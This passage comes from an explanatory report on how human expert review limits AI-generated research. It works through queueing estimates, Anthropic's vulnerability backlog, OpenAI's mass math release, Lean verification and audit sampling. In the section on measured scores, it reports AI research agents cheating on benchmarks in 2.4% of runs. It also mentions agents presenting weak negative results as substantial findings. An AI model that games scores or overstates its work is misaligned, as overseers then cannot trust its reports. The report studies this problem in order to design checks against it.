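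Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each needed days of work from experts on its exact question, but they don't give a precise number of hours. The review of the alarm paper gives some idea of where the time goes. The grader noticed that the main text and an appendix described different tests. The proposed method was the same as a published one under one description and part of a different published method under the other. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a competing method when the original code was public. Ordinary conference reviewers might miss such problems, since NeurIPS tells them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

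The graders also already knew the literature, the usual datasets and several approaches that don't work. An expert from a neighbouring area would have to learn some of this first, so a review of the same depth would probably take longer. This is another reason for the hypothetical group to plan for several days per draft instead of several hours.

### Time that scientists already spend checking

Scientists who use AI in their own work also have to check its output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking what the AI produced, according to the survey summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.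 For someone who saves seven hours a week, that means more than an hour and 45 minutes of checking.

These estimates are self-reported and can't be converted into hours per paper. Scientists often use language models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts within their own projects, where they know the data and can quickly see when something looks wrong. A reviewer who receives a finished draft doesn't have that familiarity. The balance between production and checking was also completely different in the Purdue runs, where people spent little time on production and left themselves with months of checking.

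Usage records suggest that harder work needs more attention. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, such as by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The messages don't show checking done outside the chat, so they can't be used to calculate total checking time, but they are a reason to estimate times for routine and difficult drafts separately.

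### What the hypothetical group can review

If it takes one expert three days to review a draft, the group's 40 expert-days a month are enough to review about 13 drafts once, a third of what its agents produce. Second reviews and corrections reduce that number further. The table is based on assumed times of two hours per reviewer for discussion and half a day for one expert to check a corrected draft.

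| Arrangement | Expert-days per draft | Drafts reviewed per month |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one day | 1 | 40 |
| One reviewer, three days | 3 | 13.3 |
| One reviewer, three days, plus corrections | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Two reviewers, three days each | 6 | 6.7 |
| Two reviewers, three days each, plus discussion and corrections | 7 | 5.7 |

Giving all 40 drafts a single three-day review would take 120 expert-days a month, which requires 12 experts instead of four. With four experts, six checkpoints per draft would use ten of the 40 available expert-days, and the remaining 30 would cover only ten single reviews.

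The three-day figure is still an assumption, so the group should test it on its own drafts. It could pick a few at random, have experts review them to the intended depth, and record the time each review takes, including corrections. It should then base its plan on the mean rather than the median, because a few very long reviews can take up much of the total time. If five drafts take one, one, two, two and nine days, the median is two days and the mean is three. For 40 reviews, a plan based on the median would allow 80 expert-days, but the work would take 120 at the pilot's average pace. With only five drafts, the mean depends heavily on the nine-day review, so the group should keep recording times and updating its estimate.

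## Predicting backlogs and delays

At three days per draft, the hypothetical group's four experts can complete about 13.3 reviews a month, while its agents produce 40 drafts. The backlog grows by about 27 drafts a month and reaches 320 after a year. The experts would then need 24 months to clear it, even if the agents stopped producing drafts. If the experts review drafts in order of arrival, the newest one waits that long.

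An overload this large is easy to notice. Organisers are more likely to be surprised by the long waits that develop when the experts can just keep up on average.

### Waits below full capacity

If the group cuts production to 13 drafts a month, just under the experts' capacity of 13.3, drafts will still pile up because they arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. In a quiet week the experts run out of drafts, and they can't save the unused hours for a busy one. With so little spare capacity, they work off each pile slowly, and another has often formed before they finish.

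Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case:

average months from arrival to verdict = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both quantities are in drafts per month. The last column of the table multiplies the average time by the number of arrivals.

| Drafts arriving per month | Share of capacity | Average time to a verdict | Drafts waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 0.19 months | 1.5 |
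| 10 | 75% | 0.3 months | 3 |
| 12 | 90% | 0.75 months | 9 |
| 13 | 97.5% | 3 months | 39 |
| 40 | 300% | Keeps rising | Grows by about 27 a month |

Going from 12 drafts a month to 13 makes the average time four times as long.

The formula assumes that drafts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that nobody withdraws a draft because of the wait. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with a standard deviation as large as the mean. The five review times in the earlier example (one, one, two, two and nine days) vary by almost exactly that much. If every review took the same time, drafts would spend half as long waiting for a reviewer. If the agents delivered drafts in large batches, the wait would be longer.

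The formula also simplifies by treating the four experts as one reviewer who works four times as fast. With four separate experts, the averages are slightly higher, at about 0.9 months for 12 arrivals and 3.1 months for 13. These are long-run averages, and a group that starts with no backlog and receives 13 drafts a month would take years to reach its average. Short waits in the first few months therefore don't show that the arrangement will last.

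An organiser can also choose an acceptable average time and use the formula to work out how many drafts to allow. For an average of half a month, arrivals must stay two drafts a month below capacity, at about 11.3.

Even 12 drafts a month may be too many, because the figure of 13.3 leaves out the time spent reviewing corrections. If an expert spends another half-day on each corrected draft, capacity falls to 11.4 a month, and a group that accepts 12 has a growing backlog. If one of the four experts is away for a month, capacity drops from 13.3 to ten, and 12 arrivals add two drafts to the backlog. When the expert returns, the group can complete only 1.3 more reviews a month than it receives, so it needs a month and a half to catch up.

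### What faster agents gain

Review time limits how much faster research can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes eight days of research and two days of review. If agents do the research ten times faster, it takes 0.8 days, and the whole project takes 2.8 days instead of ten, making it about 3.6 times faster. Agents that worked 100 times faster would make the project only 4.8 times faster, and even instant research couldn't make it more than five times faster. Halving the review time would do more. Combined with the tenfold research speedup, it would make the project 5.6 times faster.

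Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The calculation assumes a single project that never waits for a reviewer. If the group uses the time it saves to start more projects, the review queue gets longer, and each result may take longer to get a verdict than it did before the group used agents.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies the same law to the development of AI. It predicts that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". It also reports that code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines still matters to reviewers, who have to read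 them.

The opposing view is that better tools will raise review capacity too. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai site, it found that this tool would have detected about one in three of them. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool would have added something to human review. But the tool would have missed the rest, and the analysis doesn't show how much human reading it could replace.

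To keep up, the hypothetical group would need tools that cut review time by more than two-thirds. If a review took one day instead of three, capacity would rise to 40 drafts a month, but this would only equal the agents' output, so the formula would still give no finite wait. At 0.9 days per review, the average time to a verdict would be about a week, though it would rise if the agents produced more than 40 drafts a month.

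Less careful review may also keep a backlog from appearing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so this is only indirect evidence of weaker review. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who recalls that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

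### Conferences and journals under load

Conference organisers have to decide on papers by a fixed date, so they can't let papers wait. When submissions rise, they need more reviewers, more work from each reviewer or fewer papers to review.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The number of papers per member therefore fell by about a third. AAAI expected all authors to join the reviewer pool unless they had a good reason not to, and vetted them for research experience. After the organisers removed papers that broke the submission rules, 22,977 remained, and each received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system that AAAI was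 testing.

The AAAI organisers had worried that, at this scale, one small failure could make the process unmanageable. By their own account this didn't happen, but that doesn't establish whether the new reviewers were as good as the old ones. The solution also depended on the papers having human authors, of whom there were 75,000. When a group's agents double their output, the number of potential reviewers stays the same.

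Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have risen faster than its organisers expected. The 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives 1,200 to 1,600 as a reasonable expectation for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules such as a limit on papers per author. The limit took effect, but STOC's public list of submissions still contains 1,665 papers. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with eight if submissions had stayed at 800. Outside reviewers share the reading, but the committee still has to discuss the papers, and it feared that too many submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible.

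Journals have no fixed date, so their editors can let the queue grow or turn papers away. In 2026, one journal sent the computational biologist Stephen Turner a rejection without review. His *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which the editors wrote that submissions had risen dramatically within a few months and that their reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace". Turner doesn't name the journal, and a single case can't show how common such rejections are. He also reports that he reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal alone in six months and was turning down more requests than ever.

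*The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports broader figures from Silverchair, a company that sells software for handling manuscripts. For each manuscript they accept, editors now reject 2.49 without sending them to reviewers, up from 1.69 in 2022. A shortage of reviewers would raise this ratio, but so would an increase in weak manuscripts, and the ratio alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

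### Growth that AI did not cause

Submissions were rising long before language models could write papers. Verma notes that the number of scholarly articles has ballooned since digital journals appeared in the 1990s, and says only that the latest surge coincided with advances in AI.

Journal submissions reached 3.86 million in 2025, up 7% on the year before. In the first quarter of 2026, they were 33% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Hansen. The difference of 26 percentage points gives a rough idea of how much growth has sped up, but it doesn't measure AI's effect. AI may already have contributed to the earlier 7%, and some of the new growth may have other causes. For example, a paper can count twice if one journal rejects it and it is then submitted to another.

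Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Growth at the previous year's rate would have produced about 33,000 submissions for 2027, so the earlier trend accounts for a little over half of the actual total.

STOC is better evidence for an effect of AI, because its submissions doubled after two flat years. Two other conferences in the same field grew at about the same time, SODA by 50% and ITCS by 66%. STOC's organisers give a plausible explanation, that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. But the totals don't show how many papers AI helped to write, or how many of those would have been submitted anyway.

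The cause of a rise in submissions matters for planning. Some of the people who join a growing field can review, but if the same people each submit more papers, the reviewing work increases while the number of reviewers stays the same.

### Software flaws waiting for repair

Sometimes the people who must act on the results work outside the organisation that produced them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses the company's Mythos models to search for security flaws in important software. When the software is open source, Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain it. The company controls how many reports it sends but not how many people are available to deal with them.

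Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date shows that maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still open.

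The dashboard also shows how fast the backlog grew. On 22 May, it listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 650 more flaws each month and maintainers patched about 100 a month, so the number of unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if no more reports arrived.

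VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total of candidate flaws rose by 11,813, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so a two-month change may partly reflect when it entered the fixes. KIberblick points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the story.

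These figures all reflect repair work as well as review. After confirming a flaw, a maintainer has to write or check a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Some fixes also require a change to a technical standard that many programs share. Similarly, if a research group counted the drafts it had published instead of those its experts had read, the count would reflect more than review.

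Anthropic had a larger backlog. By October 2026 it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

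Checking reports of flaws can be a lot of work for a project's maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. Outside security firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but the two results aren't directly comparable, since curl is one project and the firms counted duplicates as valid. Still, Anthropic itself recommends *OSS Scanner* for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

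Waiting can also make a finding less useful. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity attributes the increase to flaws sitting longer, which gives others more time to find and fix them first. A late update could also account for part of the increase. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Because an attacker may rediscover a flaw, the company will shorten its usual deadline for making flaws public from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports sent from January 2027.

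A shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes, and it includes a patch with its reports where possible. A maintainer still has to check that patch. Anthropic also agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project, so findings beyond that pace wait at Anthropic.

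## Choosing which results an expert must read

With four experts, the hypothetical group can give a single three-day review to about 13 drafts a month, so the other 27 will never get one. If the experts read drafts in order of arrival, which ones go unread depends on chance. The group could instead use machines to reject some drafts, rank others by a measured score, read the most consequential ones first, sample the rest, or limit how many its agents may submit. Each of these methods saves expert time but lets some bad work through.

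### Machine checks first

The easiest way to save expert time is to run every available machine check before anyone opens a draft. Suppose the group writes a script to check that the code runs, the numbers in the abstract match the tables and the references exist. If ten of the 40 drafts fail, they go back to the agents to be fixed, and the experts avoid up to 30 days of reading. The other 30 drafts would still need 90 expert-days, more than twice what the group has. The script also misses other faults, such as a result that is already known or a conclusion that the experiments don't support. AI reviewers can catch some of these, but they also make mistakes.

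A reviewer can also require a machine check before review, which moves the work to the author. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes sending a number theory journal a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for an error, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one, and suggested writing the proof in Lean first. That took Fukui months, with AI agents doing most of the typing. Lean required a separate statement of a step that the manuscript had passed over, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript never proved it. The reviewer avoided a long search, and Fukui learned exactly where the gap was. But a journal can't require this for work that no machine can check.

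### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

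The results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. At three days per manuscript, reading all 722 would take 2,166 days of expert work, or more than eight years for one person. Some would take much longer than three days. One manuscript is 199 pages long and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

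OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for part of the collection. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems, or about 156 of 372, have a complete Lean proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 162 machine-verified papers, or 22% of the 722. The percentage is higher for problems than for papers because many problems have several manuscripts. If experts could skip the 162 proofs, they would save up to 486 expert-days and still have 1,680 left. OpenAI warns in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026, a guide to the computer science results).

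On 7 October, a day after releasing the collection, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level. These 17 cases are a minimum, because nobody could have read the whole collection in four days.

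*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, since authors can often repair the argument, and 11 papers on central problems are not a typical sample. But the result suggests that a short list of corrections is better evidence that people have read few of the papers closely than that most of the results are right.

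Another proof now supports at least one of the major results. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, written with Anthropic's Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis implies the 7/8 result, so mathematicians no longer need OpenAI's argument to know that the result is true, though they may still want to read the argument for its method.

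### What the mathematicians asked for

Before the release, OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent and unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group asked other mathematicians how a company should release such results and received more than 600 replies.

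AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) separates papers by whether anyone understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. For papers that nobody yet understands, the company has to do more of the work. It should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, and it should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, because otherwise mathematicians would have to do both afterwards. OpenAI followed some of the other recommendations only in part:

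| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Lean proofs as far as possible, with a clear statement of which papers have them | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the problems and promised more |
| The prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average computing figure |
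| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| An account of how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Funding for human understanding, distributed by existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
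| An end to testing advanced problems on closed models | Declined, saying that such tests help it develop tools for these fields |

The request for failed attempts matters to anyone deciding what to read. A model that solves 90 problems out of 100 and one that solves 90 out of 10,000 can yield equally long lists of solutions, but the second has had far more chances to produce a convincing mistake. The members also made clear that most of the checking was still to come, calling the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

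### What is left once Lean accepts a proof

When Lean accepts a proof, an expert can skip checking the proof's steps, which is usually the longest part of the review, but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose a conjecture is that every number of a certain kind has some property. If a mistake in the formal definition means that no number satisfies it, the formal statement is true only because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

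Such slips are common, even in statements that people have reviewed. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and checked the translations by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In seven others, the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. The same work reports 511 fixes to misformalised statements in a public collection of 3,604. If each fix concerned a different statement, about 14% of the collection was wrong at some point.

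The check is much shorter than a review of the proof, but its length depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. The formal statement of OpenAI's zeta result is nine lines long and uses a definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's community library, so Leech and colleagues see little opportunity to rig it. Checking a theorem about less familiar objects takes more work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language-model agents wrote all the Lean code for a result in quantum complexity theory. The researchers and an author of the original paper then traced the main theorem through every definition it used, down to Lean's basic terms, looking for a weakened conclusion or an extra assumption that would make the theorem easier to prove.

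A person also has to check how much of a paper the Lean code covers. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the problem groups in OpenAI's release and marked 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result. In two of these, including the one on the zeta function, the code it inspected covered only part of the group's claims. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

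Lean can't judge significance either, but an expert often can from the statement and introduction, which takes far less time than following the proof.

### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton object to this division of labour. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem because others read, criticise and reuse its proof. They see OpenAI's release as an attempt to skip that process. They also raise problems with the definitions, the software and the usefulness of the proofs.

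DeMillo and Lipton's example of a bad definition is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. In his proof, Euler assumed without saying so that a solid has no holes. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to define the solids for which the formula holds. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a model could make the same kind of mistake when writing a formal statement, and that mathematicians were already spending days on the definitions in OpenAI's release before they could look at the proofs.

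The software can also be wrong. Lean uses a small program, called its kernel, to check every step. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found bugs that let false proofs through, and Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the error. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so one false statement in a shared library could let Lean accept any theorem built on it.

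DeMillo and Lipton see little use in even a flawless proof if nobody can read it, because they value proofs for the techniques that other people can take from them. A machine's verdict shows only whether the proof was verified.

Fukui's reply to the 1979 argument is that once people have fixed a statement and its assumptions, a kernel can check whether a proof establishes it, so a referee no longer has to. Human judgement is still needed to choose the statement beforehand and to understand the proof afterwards. The process is still social, because people write the definitions, rerun the checks and try to explain the result, but nobody has to read each step to certify it.

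The Riemann hypothesis shows how a proof can be checked without experts reading all of it. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge had not yet mastered all the surrounding mathematics and chose not to post an enormous, unreadable paper. Volunteers rebuilt the code on their own machines and compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the result the next day. Within a week, somebody had produced a version with about 76,000 lines, and the first accounts for human readers were starting to appear.

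This case answers some of the objections better than others. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample to DeMillo and Lipton's claim that truly interesting theorems will never pass a formal checker. Using several checkers also makes a software bug less likely to matter, although the failure of Nanoda shows that separate programs can share a weakness. The mistakes in the *Annals* translations show that the concern about definitions is well founded, but that is a reason for experts to read the statements, not every line of every proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in this respect, because its formal statement had existed for years and many people had an interest in checking it. Most other results in a mass release won't get that much attention.

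Considering usefulness helps an organiser decide what to do with a verified proof, though it doesn't show whether the theorem is true. Checking the statement may be enough if a project needs only the conclusion, but somebody has to read the argument if the group hopes to learn a new method.

### From 700 Erdős problems to a handful of new results

Most AI-generated proofs don't arrive with a Lean check, and a search across many problems then has to rely on a filter and on people. Google DeepMind took this approach with Gemini in 2026. The researchers started from 700 conjectures that a public database of Erdős problems listed as open. An AI system screened the proposed answers in ordinary mathematical language, and human experts evaluated those that remained for correctness and novelty. The figures come from *From Solvers to Research*:

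| Stage | Problems | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as open and tried | 700 | 100% |
| Addressed, after AI screening and expert evaluation | 13 | 1.9% |
| Addressed, but with a solution already in the literature | 8 | 1.1% |
| Addressed with a seemingly new solution | 5 | 0.7% |

Even the last number is uncertain, because *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the system with autonomously solving four open problems in a study of the same size.

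The AI screen saved experts from considering answers to all 700 problems. But if it wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer is lost, and nobody finds out unless someone checks a sample of the rejected answers.

The opposite mistake, passing a wrong answer, matters more when real successes are rare. If a model offers a wrong answer to each of the other 687 problems and the screen passes only 2% of them, about 14 wrong answers survive alongside the 13 good ones. An expert who trusted the screen would then be wrong about more than half of the surviving answers. A group that tries many hard problems therefore needs people to read nearly everything that passes such a screen, unless the screen is much stricter, as Lean is, or a larger share of the attempts succeed.

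Experts also need to check that an answer addresses the intended question, which the first AI argument for problem 728 did not do. A correct proof of the wrong version of the problem will pass any check of its reasoning, so it helps to read the question before the proof.

### Measured scores in place of judgement

Outside mathematics, a group can sometimes give agents a measurable goal and use the scores for the first round of judging. In August 2026, Anthropic described doing this with its automated alignment researchers, agents that research how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic graded their work by benchmark scores and excluded 2.4% of the runs for cheating.

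If agents try 1,000 methods, an expert can read the code for only the 50 with the highest scores. But even if agents cheated in only 2.4% of the runs, those 24 runs would make up almost half of the top 50 if cheating raised all their scores enough. Experts therefore most need to check how an agent got its score when the score is high.

The group can exclude cheating only when somebody recognises it, and the 2.4% covers just the cases that Anthropic identified, so the true rate could be higher. Honest work can also score well by exploiting a quirk of the benchmark, then fail anywhere else. Before an expert reviews the leading methods, the group can catch some of these cases with little effort by testing the methods on data that the agents have never seen. An expert still has to judge whether the benchmark measures anything worth improving, because a score can't show that. They only have to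 do this once for each benchmark, so it takes much less time than judging each result.

### Reading the most consequential results first

When no machine can settle whether a draft is right, the group can use its expert time where an error would do the most damage. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* raises the question of what level of checking each kind of result needs. A simple way to decide is to multiply the chance that a draft is wrong by the harm if nobody notices. If one draft has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would waste 100 days of later work, the expected loss is ten days. If another has a 40% chance of being wrong but an error would waste only five days, the expected loss is two days. The group should read the first draft, even though the second is four times as likely to be wrong.

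The number of results that depend on a draft is often a good guide to how much harm an error in it would do. In OpenAI's release, one sign error invalidated three manuscripts, so an expert who had first read the one where the error occurred would have caught the fault in all three. The release also contains a 62-page answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. Reading the 62 pages first would make little sense, because a mistake in either of the other papers could invalidate the proof.

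Ranking lets through errors in drafts that look unimportant. Some of these errors will matter later, for example when an agent finds a minor result in the group's files and builds on it. The group can reduce this risk by moving a draft up the list whenever another draft cites it, and by labelling unread drafts so that nobody mistakes them for checked ones.

Somebody also has to estimate how much each result matters. The agent that wrote a draft is a poor choice, since agents in the shadow evaluations presented weak negative results as substantial findings. An expert who reads only the abstract will do better, but may still overlook an important result with a dull title. AI models have also rated the importance of open problems, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 rated highest. Mathematicians can use such a ranking to decide where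 to start, but it is a model's opinion of what matters.

### Auditing a random sample

A ranking doesn't show how many of the drafts at the bottom of the list are wrong. The group can estimate this by reviewing a random sample of them in full.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all the results contain a serious error. A randomly chosen result is free of one with probability 1 − *p*, and 59 results in a row are all free of one with this probability:

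(1 − *p*)^59

If the serious-error rate *p* were 5%, the chance of finding no serious error in 59 results would be 4.8%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. A clean audit therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a serious-error rate below about 5%. At three days per result, the audit takes 177 expert-days, and the group's four experts would need nearly four and a half months if they did nothing else.

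Tighter limits quickly become expensive:

| Random results reviewed, with no serious error found | Serious-error rate below (95% confidence) | Expert-days at three days each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 39 |
| 29 | 10% | 87 |
| 59 | 5% | 177 |
| 149 | 2% | 447 |
| 299 | 1% | 897 |

One month of the group's reviews can rule out only a very high rate of serious errors. If the experts find no serious errors among the 59 they review, the upper limit on that rate is about 5%, and finding just one raises it to about 8%.

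The calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If they notice only half of the serious errors, finding none in 59 results supports an error rate below about 10%, and the group would have to review 119 results to support a rate below 5%. The calculation also assumes a random sample. If the Purdue researchers started with the drafts they found easiest to follow, for example, their good impression of those drafts is weak evidence about the rest. The experts should also agree in advance on what counts as a serious error, or they may be tempted to call a borderline one minor.

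An audit saves time by letting a group use many results that nobody has read, at a known risk. It doesn't find the errors in those results. If OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had passed an audit of 59, as many as 36 could still be seriously wrong, and readers would not know which. That risk may be acceptable for a collection of ideas to explore, but not for a theorem that dozens of other papers will use.

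The group could combine the two methods by choosing ten of its 13 monthly reviews by stakes and three at random. It would then take about 20 months to reach 59 random reviews. The group would probably have switched to newer models several times by then, so its early reviews would cover agents it no longer used. A smaller random sample would still be useful, because three serious errors in the first six random reviews would be a clear warning.

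### Limits on what people may submit

An organiser can also reduce how many results reach the experts. STOC 2027 allows each author at most five papers and requires a video of an author explaining the work. The preprint repository arXiv caps how many papers a person may submit. Under two-tier review, every paper gets a quick look and only some get a full review.

| Rule | What it saves | What it lets through | Who bears the cost |
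|---|---|---|---|
| Five papers per author (STOC) | Reviews of an author's weaker papers | Up to five weak papers from every author | Authors with more than five good papers |
| A video by an author (STOC) | Reviews of papers that no author can explain | Wrong papers that an author can explain well | Every author, including careful ones |
| A cap on individual submissions (arXiv) | Time for the people who screen papers, and for readers | Weak papers below the cap, and anything posted elsewhere | Prolific authors, who have to wait or choose |
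| Two-tier review | Full reviews of papers that look unimportant | Errors in papers that get only the quick look | Screeners, and authors of good papers that look dull |

A limit per author leaves the first selection to the person who knows the papers best. It doesn't limit the total, because the number of authors can grow. STOC received twice its usual number of papers even with the limit in place. The limit works less well when agents write the papers. If the hypothetical group told its agents to submit only their best 11 drafts a month, it would rely on the agents' judgement of what is worth publishing, which Kirgis and colleagues found to be poor. A person would have to choose instead, which would take some of the time the limit was meant to save.

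The video is meant to stop people from submitting papers they don't understand. According to AGMAI, one of the most important norms in mathematics is that authors understand their own argument and have verified it. An author who has to explain a proof on camera has a strong reason to work through it and may find a mistake doing so. But somebody has to watch the video, and a fluent talk can make a weak argument more persuasive. For drafts written by unsupervised agents, the rule in effect requires a person to study each one before anybody reviews it.

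A limit set by one repository is easy to avoid by posting elsewhere. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, where no such limit applied. DeMillo and Lipton respond that a post on GitHub is not a scientific submission and that mathematicians have no duty to read it. In their view, whoever produces a result has to show that it matters.

Mathematicians already use forms of two-tier review. The American Mathematical Society accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks at its meetings and mainly screens out unintelligible papers and naive attempts at famous problems. Journals are stricter, but interviews that Fukui cites show that editors of leading ones also begin with quick opinions on a paper's importance and leave the slow check of correctness until later. Spending an hour screening each of the hypothetical group's 40 drafts would take five expert-days and leave 35, enough for 11 or 12 full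 reviews instead of 13. The screening is worthwhile if it replaces even two full reviews of worthless drafts with reviews of good ones.

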